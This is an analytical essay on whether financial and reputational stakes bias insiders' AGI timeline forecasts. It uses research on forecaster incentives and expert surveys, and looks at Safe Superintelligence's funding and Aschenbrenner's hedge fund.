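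On average, the owners rated their odds of success at 8.1 out of 10, and a third of them said 10 out of 10. Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. That isn't quite the same as failing, but such high rates are hard to reconcile with near certainty. The owners' optimism was also almost unrelated to their prospects. Education, experience, starting capital and six other characteristics together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds they gave themselves, and badly prepared owners were as hopeful as well-prepared ones.

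Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call post-decisional bolstering. This is a form of motivated reasoning, but an owner who did it would still be sincere. The survey can't confirm this explanation because people answered it after they had gone into business, typically a year later. Perhaps people who were already optimistic were more likely to start a business. To distinguish bolstering from this selection effect, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they decided.

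The owners also rated the odds for "any business like yours", and their average answer was much lower, at 5.9. They overrated their line of business much less than they overrated themselves. Sutskever might likewise greatly overestimate the chance that Safe Superintelligence builds AGI first and still have a reasonable view of when somebody will. A founder's faith in his own company is therefore poor evidence that he is biased about when AGI will arrive.

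### When it pays to stand out

Analysts and company founders usually gain from making optimistic forecasts. Forecasters who depend on their reputation may instead gain from making forecasts that differ from others', and economists have worked out when this happens.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assume that a forecaster's employer values the publicity from being right when others are wrong. Suppose ten forecasters all agree that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance in 2031 and a 30% chance in 2036, and that those who name the right year split a prize. If all ten say 2028, each has a 40% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, for an expected share of 4%. The first to switch to 2036 would have a 30% chance of winning the whole prize. Forecasters therefore keep switching until four name 2028, three name 2031 and three name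 2036. At that point each has an expected share of a tenth, and nobody gains by moving. Six of the ten then publicly predict a year they think is less likely than 2028.

The three economists tested the model on twenty years of forecasts of American economic growth. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters published numbers far from it. How much their forecasts differed from the average depended on the kind of firm they worked for, as the model would predict if some firms gain more from publicity than others.

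Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, compare a winner-take-all contest with a situation where the audience is trying to judge the forecaster's skill. A forecast far from the consensus is more likely to come from someone with bad information than from someone with good information. So if the audience takes forecasts at face value, a forecaster who wants to look well informed should shade his forecast towards the consensus. In a winner-take-all contest, he should exaggerate his differences from it.

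*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced Wall Street analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold ones, even after allowing for accuracy. That gives inexperienced analysts a reason to stay near the consensus. Someone who has already left his job, and who would become famous for being right but would have plenty of company if he were wrong, has less reason to.

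Whether a former OpenAI researcher's forecast follows the crowd or stands out from it depends on his audience. In 2024, a forecast of AGI by 2027 seemed bold to most economists, but it may have been common wisdom among Aschenbrenner's old colleagues. Extreme forecasts are also less risky for AGI than in the contest, because the forecaster gets attention immediately but may not be judged on accuracy for many years.

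### Declaring an interest

Disclosing an adviser's stake can make people's estimates worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to estimate the value of coins in jars they had seen only briefly, with help from advisers who had seen the jars better. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers whose interest in a high estimate was disclosed gave even higher advice than those whose interest was hidden. Participants who knew of the interest discounted the advice, but by too little, and their estimates were worse than those of participants who had not been told.

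Advisers may have been raising their figures to offset the discount they expected, as the biased forecaster in the cheap talk example would add 20 points if his listeners subtracted 10. Or they may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a listener who had been warned. Later experiments are less discouraging. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported their result in the title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it.

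A founder can't avoid a conflict of interest that comes from his life's work. It is well known that Aschenbrenner runs an AI fund, but that doesn't tell a reader whether to adjust his forecast by two years or ten.

### Stakes that punish error

Inaccurate forecasts could hurt the careers of the analysts in Hong and Kubik's sample, which limited how far they could go to please their employers. The least accurate were about 62% more likely than others to move to a less prestigious firm, and the most accurate were about 52% more likely to move to a more prestigious one. These findings partly support the brokerages' reply to critics that investors stop listening to analysts who are always wrong. Having money on a question may also make someone think harder about it.

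Forecasting researchers try to get the benefit of a stake without the conflict of interest. Suppose our fund manager, who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within five years, has to state a probability in public. After five years, he pays a fine of $1 million multiplied by the square of his error, counting AGI as 1 and no AGI as 0. If he says 30%, he expects to pay $210,000. If he says 60%, he expects to pay $300,000. His expected fine is lowest if he says 30%, so he has no reason to misstate his belief. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research has found people forecast more accurately when their pay depends on such a rule.

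If each percentage point he announces brings in $4,000 of extra fees from excited clients, his best announcement rises to 50%, where one more point would add as much to the expected fine as to the fees. If the fine were ten times as large, he would say 32%. In general, he adds F/(2A) to his honest probability, where A is the size of the fine and F is the extra fees he would earn by announcing 100% instead of 0%. A larger fine therefore reduces the bias but never removes it entirely.

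Whether a stake improves a forecast depends on what it rewards and how soon. A meteorologist learns every evening whether it rained. The small-business owners had a lot to lose but were still wildly overconfident, perhaps because most had been in business for only about a year and had learned little yet. AGI forecasters are more like the owners, because they receive fees, grants and attention now, but for most of the dates they name, the penalty for being wrong comes later.

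### AI insiders against everyone else

If stakes bias AI forecasts much, people inside AI companies should expect faster progress than people outside. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research nonprofit, surveyed 339 experts in the first three rounds of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025, about topics such as mathematics benchmarks, driverless taxis and AI's electricity use. Of these experts, 76 worked in the AI industry, and the others were computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

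The lack of a gap is more informative than a gap would have been. A stake in the industry and inside knowledge should both have pushed the industry group towards forecasting faster progress, so a gap could have come from either. The result suggests that neither has much effect on the ordinary industry employee, unless their effects happen to cancel out. But with groups this small, a modest difference could have been missed. Only 20 of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the top labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who replied, and those who didn't reply may be the ones with the strongest views or the most to keep quiet about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias and the influence of question wording as standing weaknesses of expert surveys.

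The panel was far more cautious than the people who run the labs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. Murphy and colleagues asked the panel to predict which of three scenarios its members would judge, at the end of 2030, to have come closest to the truth. The fastest scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer, drew 23% on average. That is a forecast of how the panel will vote, which isn't quite the probability of the event, but it is a long way from Amodei's prediction.

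Chief executives of AI labs have the most at stake and also see the most unreleased work, so either could explain the gap between their forecasts and the panel's. They may also have become chief executives because they always expected AGI early. Stakes can't be the whole explanation, because leaders with similar stakes disagree. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away, possibly towards the lower end, which is several years later than Amodei's forecast.

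Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments on world affairs, are a useful comparison because they have no obvious stake in AI beyond being right. On the 2025 panel, the answers of 60 superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' 69% of the time. Where the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. This could reflect a small optimistic bias among experts, but distance from superforecasters' forecasts doesn't measure bias, because those forecasts can themselves be too slow. Murphy and colleagues report that both groups significantly underestimated progress by 2025 when an earlier tournament asked them about it in 2022.

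Some of the disagreement is also about how AI research works. In a study of how AI might speed up its own development, METR (2025), a group that tests AI models, asked what evidence would change forecasters' minds. Experts thought that if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, a threefold acceleration in progress would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters did not. Such a disagreement can persist between people with no financial interest in the answer.

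The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that by the spring of 2026 both groups expected AI to have a greater effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months before, and that the superforecasters' average had risen about twice as far as the experts'. It used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI had to outperform strong professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If so, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

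Trained forecasters have moved towards the insiders' view, as one would expect if insiders had simply seen the evidence sooner. Progress was also catching up with both groups' forecasts. Their median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours. METR measured just over three hours in May, with more than seven months to go. This does not close the gap between 2047 and the end of this decade.

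Forecasts for 2025 can be checked against results, which is a better test than comparing opinions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people had forecast that year's developments in advance. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. This half was about as accurate as the people who gave later dates, who did slightly better but not by a statistically significant margin. The group as a whole underestimated some signs of AI's importance and overestimated others. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. It expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI wrote the analysis with Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which has an interest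 in how forecasts of early AGI look, though anyone can check the revenue figures. Even good forecasts for one year don't show whether the same people are right about 2030.

Forecasts from people who know what insiders know but have nothing to gain from early AGI would help separate the effect of self-interest from that of knowledge. Kokotajlo comes closer to this than the other two founders, since he was prepared to give up his OpenAI shares and still expected AGI early. Money is therefore an unlikely explanation for his dates. He could still have a stake in them if his reputation now depends on them. It is also possible that OpenAI hired him, and readers sought him out, because he already held such views.

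## What does a superintelligence-only company commit its founder to?

Sutskever kept a large stake in OpenAI after he left in May 2024. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026, he said his shares were worth about $7 billion (Reuters, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026) counts him among the largest individual shareholders. The shares were presumably worth much less when he left, but he didn't lose them by starting a rival. He gave up a salary, any further grants of shares, and his influence over OpenAI's research, though he had probably lost most of that influence already.

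He also gains if either Safe Superintelligence (SSI) or OpenAI does well. If he owned a fifth of SSI, a share assumed here only for illustration, his stake would be worth $6.4 billion at the company's last published valuation of $32 billion, slightly less than his stake in OpenAI.

### Why he left

Sutskever's testimony also bears on his motive. He told the court that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for OpenAI's board that, in his view, showed a "consistent pattern of lying" by Sam Altman, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

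After the attempt to remove Altman failed, Sutskever had good reason to leave OpenAI whether he expected AGI in five years or fifty, so his departure is almost no evidence about his timeline. Founding a superintelligence-only company is better evidence that he thinks somebody can build superintelligence, because he could have retired, taught, or joined an established lab instead.

### A promise without a date

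In Safe Superintelligence's founding statement of June 2024, Sutskever, Gross and Levy said they would advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. Without product cycles to distract them, they said, they could "scale in peace". The statement includes no date and no test that an outsider could use to tell whether a superintelligence was safe.

The statement binds Sutskever less than it seems to, because a company can rewrite its website. The people who joined or invested because of the promise constrain him more, since some of them would object if SSI became an ordinary software business. But investors might also be the first to ask for that change.

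Sutskever has already loosened the promise to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he said "Maybe" about whether SSI still planned to do this. He gave two reasons the plan might change: timelines might turn out to be long, and people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it, so there is value in having the best AI out in the world. He said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI step by step, and that this might affect SSI's plans. He thought even a "straight shot" would end in a gradual release.

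Eight months later, when SSI announced its deal with NVIDIA, it still described itself as a "straight-shot" lab with one product. The plan may have survived his doubts, or the company may not have updated its description.

His first reason for changing course bears on when he expects superintelligence. A company with a few billion dollars can skip products altogether if superintelligence is five years away, but if it is twenty years away, the company will probably need income, or at least something to show its backers. The no-product plan is therefore evidence that Sutskever wasn't expecting a very long wait when he adopted it, though only weak evidence, because he can drop the plan at any time.

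### Five to twenty years

Patel also asked Sutskever how long it would take to build the system he had in mind. He answered 5 to 20 years, which from November 2025 means roughly 2030 to 2045.

He uses the word "superintelligence" slightly differently from most forecasters. He pictures an AI that can learn any job as well as a person can, and compares it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to start. It would become superhuman after people put it to work, partly because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned. He also dislikes the term AGI, because a human being wouldn't meet the definition if it means a mind that can already do everything.

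He didn't say how likely he thought the true date was to fall within his range. Suppose he meant a 10% chance of less than 5 years and a 10% chance of more than 20, with the uncertainty spread evenly in proportional terms, so that half the median time is as likely as double. His median would then be 10 years, or late 2035, and the chance of the system arriving by the end of 2027 would be only about 0.2%. He surely didn't intend anything so exact, but on any natural reading his dates are much later than those in the *AI 2027* scenario. They are also much earlier than the median of 2050 given by the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, though the panel's definition of AGI was more demanding.

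He expects a wait because he thinks the industry's present methods are missing something. He says AI research relied on new ideas from about 2012 to 2020, and then on scaling, which means training similar models with ever more data and computing power. Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But good training data is finite, and he doesn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He expects current approaches to "go some distance and then peter out".

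Sutskever thinks the missing piece is generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar cases. He compares AI models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. The models' resemblance to the first student would explain why they pass hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce another and later bring back the first. People learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared us for driving, but it can't have prepared us for mathematics or programming, so he infers that humans have a better way of learning and that machines could have it too. He told Patel he had ideas about how but couldn't discuss them.

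That last step is the weakest part of his case for dates. He is right that human learning shows efficient learning is possible, but we can't infer from it whether researchers will need five years or fifty to find the method. Sutskever has been involved in several of the field's main advances, from the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet to the GPT models, so his hunch deserves more weight than most people's, but he gave no argument for either end of the range.

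A year after the interview, the rival labs' methods show no sign of petering out. In November 2026, FutureSearch (2026) still described rapid gains in capability at Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't refute him, since he expected current models to keep improving for a while and to earn "stupendous" revenue even after they stalled. But it makes it more likely that the rival labs will reach AGI without the idea he is looking for.

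### What founding SSI implies about dates

An outsider in early 2024 might think it equally likely that Sutskever expects superintelligence in about 2, 8 or 20 years. The outsider might also put the chance of his founding a company like SSI at 5% in the first case, because a new lab would have no time to catch up, 20% in the second and 15% in the third. Once the company exists, the outsider should give the three cases probabilities of 12.5%, 50% and 37.5%.

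These numbers are invented, but other plausible ones would also make the founding count mostly against the very shortest timelines.

SSI will probably fail if AGI arrives as soon as Kokotajlo expects. In *AI 2027*, a leading company with enormous computing power uses its own AI to speed up its research, and smaller competitors hardly matter. Sutskever's company makes sense if the leaders get stuck and leave room for somebody with a better idea. So the two founders disagree about when AGI will arrive, although people often cite SSI and the AI Futures Project together as signs that insiders expect it soon.

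Sutskever's range suits his company. Investors should back somebody else if superintelligence is 2 years off, and few could wait 40 years for it, since venture capital funds typically run for about ten years. His claim that scaling will stall also suits a lab with much less computing power than its rivals. But he may well have founded the company because he believed these things, in which case the fit doesn't count against him. His $7 billion in OpenAI shares also gives him a financial reason not to say publicly that OpenAI's approach will stall.

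### Turning down Meta

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. SSI had published nothing by the second round, which the investment firm Greenoaks led. Google's parent company Alphabet and NVIDIA also invested that spring, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

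Then Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever told Patel that he said no, and that Daniel Gross, his co-founder and SSI's chief executive, "in some sense said yes". Gross left for Meta's new superintelligence lab in mid-2025. Sutskever replaced him as chief executive, and Levy became president.

Refusing Meta's offer may have cost Sutskever more than anything else he has done for SSI, but it didn't require much confidence that SSI would succeed. Suppose Meta offered $32 billion, and SSI would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Ignoring the wait for the payoff, keeping the company has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 3.2%. Most people would want better odds before risking their whole fortune, but Sutskever still had his OpenAI shares. He may also have refused because he didn't want to work for the head of another AI company, having just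 lost a fight over who should run OpenAI.

Gross is a useful check on Sutskever because both had seen the same research. Patel told Sutskever that people don't usually leave a company that is making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Gross got a lot of money quickly by leaving, and that nobody else from SSI went to Meta.

Both points are fair, but Gross's departure should still lower an outsider's opinion of SSI's prospects somewhat. If an outsider saw a 50% chance that the research was going very well, and thought Gross had a 10% chance of leaving if it was and a 30% chance if it wasn't, his exit should lower that 50% to 25%. The colleagues who stayed are evidence in SSI's favor, though we don't know how many of them Meta tried to hire. Gross was also more of an executive and investor than a researcher, and may have wanted different things from the job.

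We can infer almost nothing from his move about when AGI will arrive, because he went from one company pursuing superintelligence to another. Someone who expected AGI within two or three years might well prefer Meta, because it already had the computers.

### NVIDIA's investment

On 27 July 2026, SSI and the chip maker NVIDIA announced that NVIDIA was investing in SSI and giving it access to Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest computing platform. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI called the investment "substantial" and said it would multiply the lab's computing power by ten within 12 months. SSI also said that its research had become "worth scaling".

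Neither company disclosed the sum. Verdict says that Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites Bloomberg for "multiple billions". Estimates of SSI's total funding also differ. SiliconANGLE, citing the data firm PitchBook, gives more than $7 billion, and Globes gives $7 billion. FutureSearch adds the three known rounds to get about $8 billion, and notes that company-profile sites list totals from $3 billion to $14.1 billion. If NVIDIA did invest $5 billion, the total would be $8 billion, since Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that SSI had already raised $3 billion.

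He declared the age of scaling over and then ordered ten times the computing power, which is consistent because his complaint was about scaling the old methods. He told Patel that new ideas seldom need the biggest computers at first. The AlexNet team used two graphics chips, and the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment. He accepted that once an idea works, more computing power helps to build the best system. By that reasoning, the NVIDIA deal means he thinks he has an idea that works.

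This would be the most important news about SSI since its founding if outsiders could check it. NVIDIA says it entered the partnership after getting "rare access" to the company's research, so at least one investor with technical expertise has seen it. But the announcement doesn't name any results, and the description of the research as "worthy of scaling up" is Sutskever's own. As FutureSearch notes, a commercial partner's endorsement isn't an independent assessment.

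NVIDIA also had reasons to invest that had little to do with SSI's research. Before the deal, SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, so NVIDIA took a customer from a competitor. Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying NVIDIA's processors. If NVIDIA invests $5 billion, SSI spends $4 billion of it on those processors, and NVIDIA makes a profit of 70 cents on each dollar of sales, NVIDIA gets $2.8 billion back. It has then paid a net $2.2 billion for its shares, so it can accept less than half the chance of success that an ordinary investor would need.

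NVIDIA has made similar deals with other labs. In September 2025, it said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems (NVIDIA, 2025). (The industry measures very large computing projects by the electricity they draw.) NVIDIA later announced what it called a significant investment in Thinking Machines Lab, which plans to install at least one gigawatt. By comparison, FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's capacity in 2028 is 0.29 gigawatts. A supplier that backs several competing labs is betting that AI companies will keep buying chips, so it doesn't need to know which of them will build superintelligence, or when.

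### What a $32 billion price says about probability

The professional investors who bought into SSI at a valuation of $32 billion may still think it will probably fail. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which buying at that valuation makes sense. It assumes that an investor wants a return of 20% a year to make up for the risk and the wait, and expects SSI to be worth nothing if it fails.

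| Years until SSI succeeds | If it is then worth $1 trillion | If it is then worth $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 20% | 2% |
| 20 | Not worth buying at any odds | 12% |

For the top left entry, $32 billion growing at 20% a year for five years becomes about $80 billion, which is 8% of $1 trillion. A $1 trillion valuation is plausible, since FutureSearch describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as having valuations on that scale. The table leaves out the shares that SSI will issue to later investors. If those shares halved an early investor's stake, each percentage would double.

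It also leaves out what SSI might sell for if its plan failed. Meta's bid suggests that a large company might pay a lot for the staff alone. If investors could recover half the $32 billion after five years, the 8% would fall to about 6.5%.

Venture capital firms spread their money over many companies, so SSI's backers can invest in it even if they think it will probably fail.

The jump in price from $5 billion to $32 billion is even harder to interpret as evidence about AGI. If investors expected a $1 trillion prize in ten years at both prices, the jump would mean they had raised their estimate of SSI's chance of success from about 3% to about 20%. But they would also pay 6.4 times as much if they kept the chance the same and expected the prize ten years sooner, or thought it was 6.4 times as big. Nobody can tell from the price alone which of these beliefs changed.

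Perhaps none of SSI's investors believed that superintelligence was coming. A stake bought at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024 was worth about six times as much on paper by April 2025, before SSI had shown any results to outsiders. To make that investment, a buyer only had to expect that others would soon want shares in a lab run by Sutskever. It could pay off even if superintelligence never came, as long as the investor sold in time.

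### The pressure that replaces customers

Sutskever argues that companies with products get caught in a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. They spend much of their computing power on serving customers and much of their researchers' time on features. Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that rivals split that money among many projects, so the gap in money available for any one line of research was much smaller than it looked.

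Another advantage of having no customers is that the founder has no sales to protect. He can say in public that current AI generalizes badly, a weakness that bears on forecasts and that the head of a company selling current AI would find awkward to admit.

SSI depends on investors for money. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would reveal itself. Until it does, SSI's survival depends on whether investors still believe in him, and they have no sales figures to judge by. If SSI spends $1 billion a year, $8 billion will last eight years. If the new computing power raises spending to $4 billion a year, the money will last two years, and he will have to persuade investors again much sooner. A founder in that position has a reason to say that the research is going well and that the payoff isn't too distant.

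Sutskever shows little sign of having given in to this. He seldom speaks in public, and someone trying to excite investors would be unlikely to volunteer that success might take 20 years. His remark that the research is worth scaling could come from a fundraiser or from a researcher with a good result.

Investors have been less restrained than Sutskever. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns part of SSI, said the company would launch its first model within days, Globes reported. The newspaper also repeated speculation that the model could keep learning as it read by updating its internal settings, which current models don't do once their training ends. It said some backers were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, but named no source. Baker may have been repeating in good faith what he had heard, but he also stood to gain from excitement about SSI.

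SSI did not launch anything in August. Soon after the rumour appeared, FutureSearch had given SSI a 38% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and it cut that to 8% in the autumn. By 14 November SSI had released nothing, and FutureSearch put the chance of a release or announcement before the new year at 5%. FutureSearch's forecasts of when SSI will have a model as good as those of the leading labs have ranged from early 2029 to April 2031. These forecasts rest on very little information, since SSI publishes almost none.

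If SSI starts selling something in 2027, that could mean Sutskever expects superintelligence later than he used to. It could also mean he wants the public to see what powerful AI is like, or that his investors have run out of patience. Outsiders would have trouble telling which explanation was right.

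## How did an essay about AGI become a hedge fund?

OpenAI and Leopold Aschenbrenner give different reasons for his dismissal in April 2024. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the "leak" OpenAI cited was a brainstorming document about the safety measures the company would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he called "totally normal" at OpenAI. He blames the dismissal on his security memo, in which he called the company's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI disputes this and many of his later claims, according to Goldman.

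Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute matters little for timelines because neither side claims that Aschenbrenner left over something he had learned about when AGI would arrive. His next steps are more informative. By early June he had an investment firm and had published an essay in which he named a year for AGI's arrival.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's essay, *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (2024), came out on 4 June 2024, according to *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an early critique. In the introduction, he claims that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, can see what is coming. He says he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. His central argument takes only a few steps.

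He measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. He estimates that each has grown about threefold a year. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, raw computing power grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold, and better algorithms added another factor of 10 to 100. In the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expects an equally large jump by the end of 2027, driven by a further 100,000-fold increase in effective compute.

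Two trends that each add half an order of magnitude a year would together give only a 10,000-fold increase in four years. Getting to 100,000 requires counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, or assuming that spending on computers speeds up. Either choice is defensible, but it raises the result tenfold.

He also expects gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious handicaps. The models of early 2024 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, and could think about a problem for the equivalent of only a few minutes. He argues that removing those handicaps would turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee who could work alone on a project for weeks.

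He concludes that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible." He uses "AGI" to mean AI that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he thinks such systems could do basically any remote job. He then expects hundreds of millions of copies of these systems to make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, producing superintelligence by the end of the decade.

"Strikingly plausible" could describe a 20% chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2027, or a 60% chance. Later in the chapter he writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027", which sounds like more than 50%, but he soon warns that the error bars are large. In an addendum he puts the most likely year late in this decade. He adds that if AGI hasn't arrived within five to ten years it may be a long way off, because spending can't keep multiplying once a single cluster of computers costs a trillion dollars.

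The step from computing power to ability is less certain than the trends themselves. We can measure how much computing power went into GPT-4, but not how much an AI researcher's job requires, and Aschenbrenner admits that his comparison with schoolchildren is rough. He also sees a real chance that progress stalls as the labs run out of training data, but guesses that they will find a way round this because researchers have got past every earlier obstacle. Sutskever, to whom he dedicated the essay, said the following year that he expected current methods to peter out.

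### From AGI to power stations

In a later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner works out what hardware the labs would need if the trends continued.

| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Power it needs | World investment in AI that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | $500 billion |
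| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | $8 trillion |

A cluster drawing 100 gigawatts would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States generates. American generation had grown barely 5% in a decade, so Aschenbrenner thought power would be the hardest thing to find. He worried less about chips, since AI took up less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. But he expected shortages of fast memory and of the packaging that connects the memory to the processors.

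This demand doesn't depend on AGI arriving on time. Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster would be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proved harder than he expected. So a delay of a few years could increase orders for chips and power, as long as the labs and their investors kept trying.

He ends the chapter with a hint to investors. He gives the stock-market symbols for Nvidia and TSMC, leaves readers to work out what it all means for the shares, and adds that this is "not even close to fully priced in". Analysts expected Nvidia's 2025 revenue to be $120 billion to $130 billion, but he thought it would obviously exceed $200 billion.

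### The fund's terms

The fund started gradually, according to official records pieced together by the blogger kiankyars (2026), although The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes it as launching alongside the essay. The management firm was formed in Delaware on 6 May 2024, four weeks before the essay was published. On 23 September the fund notified the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, that it would be selling stakes, and it made its first sale on 1 November.

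The Collison brothers, Friedman and Gross put in about $225 million at the start, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who had worked at the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund, became director of research. By March 2026 the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors.

One of those investors told Goldman he had asked Aschenbrenner why he wasn't starting a venture capital fund, which seemed the obvious choice. Aschenbrenner answered that AGI would affect the whole economy so much that he could take full advantage of it only in the world's most liquid markets.

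The fund's filings give a minimum investment of $5 million, but bitfinance's *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader* gives $25 million. Many clients agreed to leave their money in for years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. This is some evidence that they expected the AI boom to last more than a year, since otherwise they would have wanted to be able to withdraw their money. The management firm charges a percentage of assets and a share of profits, according to FINTRX's profile *Situational Awareness LP*, which doesn't list the rates.

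Aschenbrenner has almost all of his net worth in the fund, but most of the fund belongs to other people. In its March 2026 registration, the firm reported that it and people connected with it owned about 4%. If the firm takes 20% of profits, a common rate for hedge funds, and a $1 billion fund doubles, the insiders make $40 million on their own stake and the firm collects $192 million of the clients' $960 million gain. If the fund halves instead, the insiders lose $20 million and the clients lose $480 million. Aschenbrenner owns between half and three quarters of the firm, so he had a strong reason to take risks even if he was only moderately confident.

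Losing nearly all of one's savings is still painful, so the 4% doesn't suggest that he is insincere.

### What the filings disclose

US rules require an investment manager with at least $100 million in listed US securities to report them within 45 days of the end of each quarter, as the law firm Seward & Kissel (2026) explains. The report, called a 13F filing, covers shares and listed options but leaves out direct short sales (bets that a share will fall), swaps, private stakes, cash and many foreign shares.

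Situational Awareness LP filed its first *Form 13F-HR* (2025) with the SEC on 11 February 2025. It lists six holdings, which Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP* tabulates. Three power producers, Vistra, Talen and Constellation, made up 43% of the total. The rest was in the chip designer Marvell and in Vertiv and Modine, which make cooling and electrical equipment for data centres. The table tracks the filings from then on, using kiankyars's figures up to the end of 2025 and figures from *Every Position* and the data service Arkolith for March 2026.

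| End of | Total shown | Shares only | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion | Marvell, Vistra, Vertiv |
| March 2025 | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion | Intel call options, Broadcom |
| June 2025 | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion | Put options on a chip-industry fund, Intel call options |
| September 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.2 billion | Intel call options, CoreWeave |
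| December 2025 | $5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Bloom Energy, CoreWeave call options, Intel call options |
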